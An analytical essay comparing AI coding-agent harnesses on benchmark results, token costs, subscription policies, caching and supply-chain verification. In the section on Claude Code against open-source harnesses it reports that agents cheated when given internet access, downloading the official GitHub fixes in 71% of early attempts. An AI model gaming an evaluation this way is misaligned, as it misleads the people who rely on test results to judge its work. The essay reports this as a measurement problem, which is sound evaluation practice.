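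So the study makes a large average advantage unlikely, but it doesn't show that the harnesses are equally good. A five-point advantage for the maker's harness would fit both results, and would matter to someone who uses an agent all day. The intervals also apply only to this set of tasks, which Arjmandi chose partly for disagreements between the two makers' pairings. The 80 tasks include all 24 such disagreements from the full collection of 256, so disagreements are overrepresented.

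With Opus 4.8, the overall difference combines two opposite results:

$$\frac{61}{80}\times(-9.0)+\frac{19}{80}\times 23.7\approx -1.2$$

Anthropic's harness did worse on repository tasks and better on contest problems. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random, a gap this large appeared only about three times in a thousand. But Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and calls the gap a pattern for a new study to test. Most professional programming happens in repositories, so if the pattern is real, Anthropic's harness is worse at the work where users would most want it to be better.

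Codex is itself open-source, so the GPT-5.5 comparison is between a maker's harness and a neutral one, not between closed and open.

### Time and money

The makers' harnesses were faster. The median completed run with Opus 4.8 took 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 in deepagents. With GPT-5.5, it took 280 seconds in OpenAI's harness and 420 in deepagents. Arjmandi stopped any run that reached 20 minutes. With Opus 4.8, he stopped 32 of 160 runs in deepagents and one in Anthropic's harness.

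When a run was stopped, the existing code was still tested, and 11 of those 32 runs passed. Under the rule in Arjmandi's early design documents, they would have been failures. Anthropic's harness would then have led by roughly 5.6 points and Codex by about 3. A user who wants the agent to finish by itself may prefer this stricter rule.

Deepagents also seems to have cost more than the model makers' own harnesses. With Opus 4.8, each solved task cost about $5.07 in deepagents at list prices, 1.6 times the $3.10 it cost in Anthropic's harness. The ratio falls to 1.3 using the higher cost that Anthropic's software reported for its own runs. With GPT-5.5, deepagents cost 1.2 times as much as Codex.

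The Opus figures are incomplete, however, because 58 attempts on the Anthropic account ended without a record of their token use. The account balance fell by $989, but the records account for only $701. Per solved task, deepagents would have cost 0.7 times as much as Anthropic's harness if the missing $288 all came from Anthropic's harness, and 2.3 times as much if it all came from deepagents, so we don't know which harness actually cost less. The OpenAI account had only six such attempts, and Arjmandi's estimate there came within 2% to 4% of the bill.

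An August version of the paper gave much higher ratios, 2.6 and 1.8. Arjmandi withdrew them after finding that the software had counted deepagents' cached tokens twice.

A similar problem may affect the most dramatic cost figure in this field. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only that largest gap came close to statistical significance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

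| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The Goose figures look too low. With Qwen, they work out to about 13,000 tokens per attempted task over 18 turns, or roughly 750 per turn. A harness that resends its instructions and the whole conversation each turn should use far more. Vats and Golev took the totals from each harness's own reports and acknowledge that differences in accounting may explain part of the gap. Goose may well use fewer tokens, but a factor of 40 is hard to believe.

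Their observations about how the harnesses failed don't depend on the token counts. With both models, Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands sometimes ended with plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

### Claude Code against open-source harnesses

Liu and Han provide the most direct comparison of closed and open harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-agent on public bug-fixing tasks, and repeated many of the runs to see how much results varied by chance.

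Claude Code comes from the maker of Claude Opus 5.5, but it did not clearly outperform two other harnesses running the same model. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, while Mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1%, Mini-SWE-agent 93.1% and OpenCode 93.4%. Claude Code's lead of about two points could be real, but it was not statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

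No harness was consistently best. Across all seven models, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes on the hard tasks, the same as repeating a run, while changing the model altered 26%.

Some pairings did differ by much more than chance would explain. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the easier tasks than the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that OpenCode limited the length of each response and did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the limit. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A harness that works well with one model may therefore not work well with another.

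The cost differences also depended on the model. With Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost nearly the same, at $0.39 to $0.42 per hard task. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost more than three times as much as OpenCode per solved task, partly because its instructions and tool definitions took up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in Mini-SWE-agent.

These tests were run offline because many agents cheated when they had internet access. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Comparisons that use public tasks and allow internet access may partly measure how readily each agent looks up the answer.

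*GameASG-Bench* (2026) found a similar tie in game development. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 of 47 tasks in Claude Code and 18 in the open-source Codex CLI, although eight of the tasks it completed in each harness were ones it failed in the other. Codex CLI used 44.6% fewer output tokens.

### Tests that makers' harnesses won

The strongest result for a maker's harness comes from *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), which tested four GPT models on 16 machine-learning competitions in Codex and in three specialised research harnesses. Codex won with every model, by 6.3 to 68.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it earned a medal in all 16 competitions, while the best rival earned one in 11.

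These gaps are large enough to take seriously, even though each pairing ran only once per task. The paper attributes them to the fit between model and harness. But the other harnesses were research systems designed around other models, so the results are weak evidence about OpenCode or Pi. The paper also tested DeepSeek's harness. With an older DeepSeek model, it earned fewer medals than two of the three research harnesses, but with a newer one it beat all three. OpenAI and DeepSeek both publish the source code of their harnesses, so a user who wanted these results wouldn't have to give up access to it.

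*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave more consistent results on 36 long engineering tasks in their makers' harnesses than in Claude Code, though their best results hardly changed. This consistency matters to someone who runs a task once and uses the result.

A maker's harness can do very badly with another company's model. In *kw-bench*, Salapa (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reconstruct five years of a fictional company's tax records. The model scored 0.54 out of 1 in OpenCode and zero in both Claude Code and Codex. Opus 5.5 scored 1.000 in Claude Code and 0.9986 in micro-cc, an independent harness. This was a single accounting task, and Liu and Han ran a DeepSeek model in Claude Code without such trouble, so the zeros don't show that DeepSeek models always fail in these harnesses.

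### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Makers also change their harnesses often, and the changes don't always help. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted releases of five open-source harnesses up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. For comparison, the code editor VS Code averaged 0.8.

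The researchers then tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its own models. Using one Qwen model on their own server, they had every release attempt the same 50 bug fixes twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The releases fixed between 23% and 39% of the bugs, with no significant upward trend, and an early release did best. With only 50 tasks, the researchers could have missed a small improvement.

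Token use, however, clearly rose. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000, a 71% increase that the paper rounds up to "nearly double". Later versions sent slightly longer instructions and took 18% more turns, and each turn sent everything before it again.

Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens while fixing the same share of bugs. Because the source was public, Ben Sghaier and colleagues could look for causes. Two of the six sets of changes in that release affected how the agent worked. One rewrote the search tools, and the other changed how tool output reached the model. The researchers plausibly attribute the increase to these two, but they didn't confirm it by removing each change and rerunning the tests. Both changes had passed all the project's automated checks, none of which measured token use.

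Users who notice such a decline usually blame the model. The researchers cite complaints about Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and Qwen Code, but they left Claude Code out of their study because its source is closed. Outsiders can still test old versions of a closed harness, as Liu and Han did with a year-old release of Claude Code. With Opus 5, the old release solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks at 0.44 times the cost of the current version, which solved 35 or 36. The saving came mainly from the old release not turning on extended reasoning by default, which Liu and Han could identify, but a change with no visible setting would be much harder to trace.

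### When Claude Code got worse

In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude had become careless and forgetful. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model because the company was short of computing power. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, denied this and said the analyst had probably misread some of the data.

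On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its own products, including Claude Code. Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame".

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Less thorough work |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and probably faster use of paid limits |
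| Instruction to keep responses short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop in one of Anthropic's tests |

Anthropic had told users about the first change in a pop-up message and the changelog. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, and the company took more than a week to find its cause. Weeks of internal testing also didn't reveal the harm from the third change. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits and promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

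If Claude Code's source history had been public, outsiders could have seen the new instruction the day it shipped and searched the March changes for the bug. They might not have found the bug, since Anthropic's own reviewers had missed it, but they could have checked the harness as well as the model. Even without the source, someone recording Claude Code's traffic could have seen the instruction and noticed that earlier reasoning was missing, but they couldn't have identified the code change that removed it.

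Users need the history as well as the current source for this kind of work, but the makers of Grok Build and ZCode didn't publish the history. Even Codex's full history wouldn't show a change in the instructions that OpenAI's servers supply.

Running the same model in a second harness can help to show whether a fault lies in the harness or in the model service. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a developer who ran Opus 4.6 through the API in another harness should have seen no decline, and could have concluded that Claude Code was at fault. By contrast, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in Claude's responses in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure faults, which a developer could not have found by reading a harness's source code.

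### Convenience

The maker's own harness is usually easier to set up. One account covers the program and the model, and the maker has already chosen settings such as reasoning effort. *Skill Roulette* (2026) lists the default effort in October as medium for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. Someone using a neutral harness may have to find a good setting by trial and error. Running Claude Code with an OpenAI model, or Codex with an Anthropic one, requires a service that translates between the two companies' interfaces.

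Other features depend on the maker's servers. Users can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions or a Claude subscription in OpenCode. Model makers may also provide better support. By February 2026 OpenCode's developers had closed 54% of the issues users had filed, compared with 78% for Codex and 82% for Gemini CLI.

Features that run on the user's machine are easier to copy. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi all read the same skill format, and OpenCode also supports subagents and MCP. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its names for hooks, which let users run their own scripts at set points in a session.

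## What inference costs and who pays for it

Users can buy inference for a coding agent in three ways:

- A flat subscription costs the same every month, up to a usage limit. The seller often ties it to its own harness.
- Metered API access charges for every token and works in any harness that accepts the user's API key.
- Competing hosts serve open-weight models, usually also by the token. Several companies can offer the same model, so a user who dislikes one host's price or terms can move to another.

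For heavy users of a leading closed model, the flat subscription is usually by far the cheapest way to pay for it. This pricing gives the model's maker a lot of influence over which harness people use.

### How Anthropic restricted its subscriptions

Until January 2026, people could sign in to OpenCode with a Claude subscription. OpenCode labelled its requests to Anthropic's servers as if they came from Claude Code. On 9 January, Anthropic confirmed that it had tightened its safeguards against this. According to VentureBeat, the new checks also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began reversing those bans.

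Anthropic cited the support problems described earlier, but critics on the forum Hacker News pointed to cost. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Claude Code limits how fast people eat, while an agent in another harness could run all night. One commenter estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while the top plan cost $200.

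Other critics saw lock-in. Invidious Musings, in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), prefers OpenCode's interface but can't use a Claude subscription there. The subscription also works only on Anthropic's own servers, so an outage there stops a subscriber's work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude too, but at metered prices. Both groups of critics may be right. A company that sells tokens below list price has a reason to limit how many tokens people use, and a reason to want something in return, such as customers who get used to its harness.

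The rules changed repeatedly during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Anthropic blocks harnesses that imitate Claude Code |
| March | OpenCode removes its Claude sign-in |
| 4 April | Anthropic starts charging subscribers separately for use in third-party harnesses |
| May | Anthropic announces a monthly credit for third-party agents |
| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the May plan |
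| 7 October | Anthropic adds monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans |

The April notice, quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, applied first to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. Boris Cherny gave a more specific reason this time, saying that third-party tools often bypassed the prompt cache, so Anthropic had to repeat work it had already done (*Anthropic Reverses Third-Party Agent Ban, Introduces Agent SDK Credit Tier*). The May plan would have allowed these tools again, with a fixed credit that didn't roll over. It was meant to close the gap between subscription and API prices. With OpenClaw, a $20 subscription could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*.

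As of November, Anthropic did not let third-party developers offer Claude sign-in in their own products or send their users' requests through a subscription. Its announcements have not always been clear. An earlier documentation update barred the use of subscription credentials in any other tool, but after an outcry Anthropic said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*.

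Sources conflict on how Anthropic charges for third-party apps used with a Claude subscription. The June update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says these apps still draw on the subscription's limits, but in July Pi was warning people who signed in with a Claude account that Anthropic would bill them per token. Perhaps "third-party apps" means only programs built on Anthropic's own developer kit. Anyone planning to leave Pi running overnight on a Claude account should check the usage page first.

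The October credits soften the restriction considerably. Anthropic gives Max subscribers $100 of API credit a month and Ultra subscribers $200, which is what the plans cost. The credits don't cover Claude Code or the Claude apps, but subscribers can spend them in OpenCode through an ordinary API key. A Max subscriber who uses OpenCode can therefore get the whole subscription fee back in tokens, though at list prices those tokens run out much sooner than the allowance in Claude Code.

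OpenAI took the opposite approach in January, when it worked with OpenCode to let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans there. OpenAI's own harness is open-source, so it had no closed product to protect. Google's individual subscribers lost an open option in June, when the company ended the consumer service behind Gemini CLI in favor of a closed successor.

### The cost of a solved task

Prices per million tokens say little until they are combined with how an agent uses tokens and how often it succeeds:

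$$\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{U\,p_U+C\,p_C+O\,p_O}{s}$$

Here $U$, $C$ and $O$ are the average numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens in one attempt, each $p$ is the matching price, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Dividing by $s$ includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of each solved task. If half the attempts fail, each solved task costs twice as much as one attempt.

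Take the earlier example of a 50-request session, with 118,000 tokens of new input and 3,332,000 tokens read from the cache. Suppose the model also writes 500 tokens per request, or 25,000 in total. With Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, the session costs:

$$0.118\times\$10+3.332\times\$0.20+0.025\times\$40\approx\$2.85$$

The $10 price covers processing new input and storing it in the cache for five minutes. Without storage, new input costs $8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a similar storage charge. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists no separate storage charge, so the table uses its ordinary price for uncached input.

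| Model | New input, per million | Cached input | Output | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | $6.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $2.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $1.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.04 |

Both DeepSeek models are open-weight and cost twice as much at peak times. The Flash prices come from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), updated in October, and the V4 Pro prices come from DeepSeek's 8 September price list. DeepSeek planned to send all V4 Pro requests to the cheaper V4.1 Flash from 14 September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), but Yotta Labs reports that DeepSeek backed away from the plan.

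In August, Hegghammer compared output prices alone: $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5, $4.50 for GLM 5.2 and $0.30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fable's price was about 167 times Flash's. Fable's price has since fallen and Flash's has risen, so the ratio between their current versions is about 67 off-peak and 33 at peak. At Hegghammer's price for GLM 5.2, the output in this session would cost 11 cents, plus an unknown amount for the input.

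Output price alone can also be a poor guide to what a session costs. GPT-6 Astra's output price is only 25% higher than Fable's, but the session costs more than twice as much on Astra because its cached input price is five times as high. Cached input makes up over half of the Astra bill. On GPT-6 Sol, a much cheaper OpenAI model, the session would cost about $1.15 at OpenAI's rates of $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output.

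Models never use exactly the same number of tokens, although all these calculations assume they do. Some need more turns or write long hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output.

### When cheap tokens save little money

Suppose Fable solves 80% of a programmer's tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 60% (both rates are invented). Each solved task then costs $3.56 in tokens with Fable and $0.07 with Flash. Flash would have to fail nearly 99% of tasks before its tokens cost more per solved task than Fable's.

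But somebody has to look at the result of every attempt, including the failures. If that takes ten minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, each attempt costs another $10:

| Model | Success rate (assumed) | Tokens per solved task | Tokens and review per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80% | $3.56 | $16.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | $0.33 | $17.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60% | $0.07 | $16.74 |

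Fable is now slightly cheaper than either DeepSeek model. Flash would cost the same as Fable at a success rate of about 63%. Success rates therefore matter more than token prices to a professional whose time is expensive. The model with cheaper tokens has a much clearer advantage when automatic tests can do most of the checking, when the tasks are easy enough for both models, or when the user is a student or hobbyist who doesn't count their time as a cost.

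### When a subscription is cheaper

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200, according to IntuitionLabs (2025, updated 2 December 2026). For someone who would otherwise pay for Fable by the token, Max becomes cheaper at the 36th session of the month, or fewer than two sessions per working day, and Ultra at the 71st. Fable costs extra on Pro, but Pro includes Opus 5.5 and becomes cheaper than paying for Opus by the token at the 12th session.

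These thresholds assume that the plan's limits allow that many sessions. Anthropic publishes the limits only relative to one another. Max allows five times as much weekly use as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times as much as Pro. Fable can account for at most half of the weekly limit on either plan.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the limits by buying subscriptions and running long coding tasks until it reached them. In June, TechSpot reports, it found that a $200 Claude plan allowed about $8,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. Both companies have changed their plans since, but even a small fraction of either amount would cover 71 of these sessions. The subscription is therefore much better value for anyone who codes with Claude every day and is happy with Claude Code.

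A user who is satisfied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have to run about 470 off-peak sessions a month to spend $20. For that user, a Claude subscription makes sense only if Claude's better results are worth the money.

Large companies usually can't buy a flat-rate plan. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers used to pay $40 or $200 per user and now pay $10 or $20 for access, plus a separate charge for tokens. According to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, Claude Code costs enterprises $150 to $250 per developer per month on average, and 90% of users stay below $30 per active day. Because these companies already pay by the token, they lose little by using an open harness, and they may have more to gain from a harness that uses fewer tokens.

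### What a cache miss costs

Without any caching, the Fable session would cost $28.60, ten times as much. In a more realistic example from Anthropic's cost guide, a session with the older Sonnet 4.6 read 940,000 tokens from the cache and cost $0.55. At the ordinary input price, the session would have cost about $3.05.

Most harnesses get caching mostly right, so the practical question is how often they break it. Wren found several ways that OpenCode did so, besides those described earlier:

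- It put the current date in the instructions at the start of every request, so the whole cache became useless at midnight.
- If a user had replaced the default instructions for "Build" mode only, switching to "Plan" mode changed the start of the request and lost the cache.
- To summarise a long conversation, it put a new prompt in front of the old text, and the model had to process everything again.

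These faults made Wren wait longer, but for a metered user they also raise the bill. If the cache fails on the last request of the Fable session, the provider has to process about 116,000 tokens at $10 per million instead of reading them from the cache at $0.20 per million. This adds $1.14, or 40% of the whole bill. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same miss also adds 40%, but that is less than two cents.

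OpenCode's pruning of old tool results, which its developers say they have turned off, made later requests shorter but could cost more than it saved. Wren estimated that each round of pruning caused a cache miss of at least 40,000 tokens, which would cost an extra $0.39 with Fable. If the pruning removed another 40,000 tokens, each later request would cost $0.008 less, so it would take 49 more requests to recover the $0.39.

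Users can cause cache misses too. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so it can expire while a user is on a long phone call. Keeping the cache for an hour avoids this, but raises the price of storing new input from 1.25 times to twice the base price.

Claude Code now shows users how well caching is working, including the number of misses and, when it can identify one, a likely cause. The sample in Anthropic's guide shows 91% of input coming from the cache and two misses that stored 310,200 tokens again in a one-hour cache. At Fable 5.2's prices, those two misses would have cost nearly $5. The counts come from the provider's responses, so an open harness could display them too. This display is worth looking for in any harness, and it matters more to users' bills than the licence does.

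Under a flat subscription, the provider bears some of the cost of a miss. Cherny's argument for the April restriction is therefore stronger than the earlier argument about support, and Wren's findings are consistent with it. But Anthropic didn't need to ban other harnesses to protect itself from waste. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, found that plans count each kind of token separately against the user's allowance, so a wasteful harness should exhaust its user's limit sooner. The provider still loses if that user would otherwise have left most of the allowance unused, and flat plans depend on many customers doing so.

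### Who pays for the cheap plans

Megalaa and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing power it uses for inference. If those rough figures are right, other customers pay about six times as much for the same amount of computing:

$$\frac{90/60}{10/40}=6$$

This doesn't prove that Anthropic loses money on subscriptions, because API prices include a margin of unknown size. A plan that provides $8,000 of tokens at list price may cost the company far less to serve, and most subscribers won't reach the limit. If subscriptions do lose money, metered customers or investors have to cover the loss. Megalaa and colleagues regard the plans as marketing that can make economic sense. A developer who gets used to Claude Code at home may later ask an employer to buy it at metered prices.

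Open-source harnesses get little of this subsidy when the model's maker limits its subscription plans to its own program. An open harness can be just as good and still look expensive because its users pay list price for the same model. Differences in spending between Claude Code and OpenCode users therefore reflect Anthropic's pricing more than how well either program works.

### Paying with data

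Users may also give up their data in exchange for cheap inference, if the provider trains on their conversations. A plan's terms are a better guide to this than its price. On Anthropic's individual plans, the company may train on users' conversations unless they opt out, whether they pay nothing or $200 a month. On Team and Enterprise plans, it doesn't train on customers' data by default. A small firm whose staff use personal accounts therefore has weaker protection than one with a Team plan.

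Hegghammer points out that even when users opt out of training, Anthropic keeps the right to train on conversations flagged for safety review. Separately, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company stores Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can still get zero data retention.

Claude Code isn't part of Anthropic's free plan, so the free plan's terms matter mainly to people who paste code into the chat window.

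A provider may charge little because it has an efficient model, cheap electricity or investors willing to wait for a return, so a low price isn't evidence that it trains on users' code. An upload like Grok Build's isn't evidence of training either. Users who want to know whether a provider trains on their code can check the terms for their exact plan, since one company's terms can differ between its chat app, its subscription and its API.

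### Whether low prices will last

In August, DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash output from $0.28 per million tokens to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak, according to the reseller APIYI. The price of cached input rose by up to five times. Within a month, in September, DeepSeek reversed part of the increase with V4.1 Flash. The 50-request session cost 3 cents before August, 7 cents off-peak or 13 cents at peak after the rise, and 4 or 9 cents with the new model.

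As of September, DeepSeek's peak hours were 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. A programmer in Berlin pays the higher price for much of the morning, while one in New York doesn't pay it during office hours. DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices and advises customers to check its pricing page regularly.

Even after a fivefold price increase, though, V4.1 Flash would cost much less than Fable. Open weights also limit how much any one host can charge, because customers can get the same model from another host. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. But this limit on prices applies only to existing models, and a developer can decide not to publish the weights of its next one.

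US restrictions on advanced chips could raise the cost of DeepSeek's own service or slow its growth, though DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips gives it some protection. A host in Ireland that runs downloaded DeepSeek weights doesn't depend on DeepSeek's chips, but it needs DeepSeek to keep training and releasing good models. The restrictions are therefore a bigger threat to future open-weight models than to today's prices.

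Closed models have become cheaper too. Fable 5.1 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Subscription costs are harder to predict, because a company can keep the price and reduce the usage it includes. Megalaa and colleagues report that OpenAI halved the usage in its $200 plan and then removed the comparison between plans from its pricing page. They add that companies can also change limits without announcing it. SemiAnalysis's estimates favoured ChatGPT's $200 plan in June, but by October the firm described Anthropic's subscriptions as worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's. The workloads may not have been identical, but one month's allowance is still a poor basis for choosing a harness for the next few years.

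Competition has so far benefited users. Megalaa and colleagues say that OpenAI's generous usage limits repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts. SemiAnalysis expects that companies will soon be able to serve a model as good as Claude Opus 4.8 profitably for $20 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. The newest models would still cost more, and companies may sell them only by the token. If that happens, subscribers to closed products will lose much of their price advantage over users of open harnesses.

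### What to do with the savings

Cheap open-weight inference makes it practical to combine an open harness with a separately chosen model and host. It also encourages people to send their code to the cheapest host, often a company they know almost nothing about. A host can store requests or serve a weaker model than it advertises. By Gold's reasoning, it can also run commands on the user's machine.

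A hundred sessions a month with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $4.30 off-peak. A host that charged three times as much, but offered zero data retention and a contract enforceable in the user's own country, would cost about $13, still less than Claude Pro. Choosing an unknown host at the lower price would save less than $9 a month, too little to justify the risk to a company's source code.

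## Checking a harness on your own machine

Users with free tools and a test computer can find out a good deal about what a harness does. The check has five steps, and only matching the program to its source requires published code, though the code also helps in finding server-side flags. An individual might run only the traffic test, while a company could run the whole check on each version it approves.

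### 1. Match the program to its source (needs source code)

Most people install a harness as a ready-made file, which may differ from the code in the public repository. The attack on Cline took advantage of this on 17 February 2026, when someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the attacker added one line, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The main program was identical to the previous release, and the attacker did not change the source repository.

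npm accepts any archive that a package's owner uploads, as Nesbitt (2026), in *Reproducible builds in language package managers*, explains. Its checksums show only that the archive hasn't changed since then. To connect a file with its source, users need signed provenance or a reproducible build.

With signed provenance, the maker builds the program on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, and a signed record links the file to a particular commit and build process. Cline's earlier releases had such records, but version 2.3.0 had none. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the missing record 14 minutes after publication. People still downloaded the package about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later.

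A genuine provenance record doesn't rule out tampering during the build. Cline's workflow for sorting bug reports shared a cache with its nightly release process, so an attacker could plant files there and run code during an official build.

A reproducible build would expose the change. The Reproducible Builds project lists three requirements: the same source must always produce the same output, the maker must record or define the build tools, and users must be able to recreate that environment and compare results. A user compiles the published commit and compares the SHA-256 hash of the result, a short fingerprint, with that of the official file. If the hashes differ, a tool called diffoscope shows where the files differ. The cause is often harmless, such as a timestamp. On macOS and Windows, the user also has to remove the maker's code signature before comparing, because nobody else can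 recreate it.

Makers of the leading harnesses offer parts of this:

- Claude Code has a signed list of checksums for every release since 2.1.89, according to Anthropic. A match proves that Anthropic published the file, but not what the program does.
- Codex CLI's npm packages have had provenance since September 2025, and OpenAI added signing for the Linux program that December.
- Cline now publishes its npm package only with provenance.
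- Flathub's *Build status of ai.opencode.opencode* marked five OpenCode builds as "reproducible" in April and May 2026. Flathub is an app store for Linux. The label is good evidence about the source only if Flathub compiles the program itself, since repackaging a ready-made file can be reproducible too.

No outsider appears to have compiled any of these harnesses from source and exactly matched the official release. This can be done for large programs: *Matching Hashes* (0xB10C, 2026) describes rebuilding Bitcoin Core with a different build system and getting exactly the official file, though it took a three-year side project. Most users would find it easier to compile the harness themselves and run the result. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes another shortcut, running the build inside protected hardware that certifies which source code the program came from. Users can check this certification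 almost instantly, but they have to trust the hardware.

Even a file that matches perfectly can contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program and inserts its own malicious code into new versions of the compiler. The source of both programs looks clean, and everyone who builds with that compiler gets the same bad file. Rebuilding with independent tools can reveal the backdoor.

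A match also doesn't show that the source is safe. In 2024 a developer found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux. The attacker had become a trusted maintainer, hidden the harmful code in test files, and put the activating script only in the release archive. Anyone who rebuilt xz from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

### 2. Fix the version and look for server-side flags (source code helps)

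Claude Code's standard installer updates the program in the background, so a user could test one version on Monday and run another on Tuesday. Users can install an exact version and set `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to stop background updates while still allowing manual ones, or `DISABLE_UPDATES` to block both. Companies can also prevent Claude Code from starting if its version is outside a chosen range.

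Staying on an old version means missing security fixes, so a short delay before updating is a reasonable compromise. Claude Code's "stable" channel is typically about a week behind, and StepSecurity's tool by default blocks changes that bring in an npm package less than two days old. Either delay would have avoided the altered Cline release.

Staying on one version of a harness doesn't freeze its behaviour, because the vendor can still change server-side flags. Such a flag stopped Grok Build's uploads, and open-source harnesses have them too. In February 2026, *feat(context): add remote configuration for tool output masking thresholds* (by Gemini CLI developer abhipatel12, 2026) let Google use one of its services to change the limits that control when the harness hides tool output from the model, without an update. Claude Code's leaked source contained dozens of feature flags, according to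 Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

With the source code, users can search for these flags and see what each one controls. In Gemini CLI they can also see the default that applies if Google's server doesn't respond.

The traffic test in the next step may capture a flag's current value. When cereblab tested Grok Build, the server's settings response included the upload switches and a limit of 1 GiB per uploaded file. Comparing a saved copy of this response with later ones would reveal a change. If an important value changes, the user should repeat the test, even if the program file is the same. A vendor can also send different settings to different accounts, so it's best to test with the account you'll use for real work.

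### 3. Record the traffic (no source code needed)

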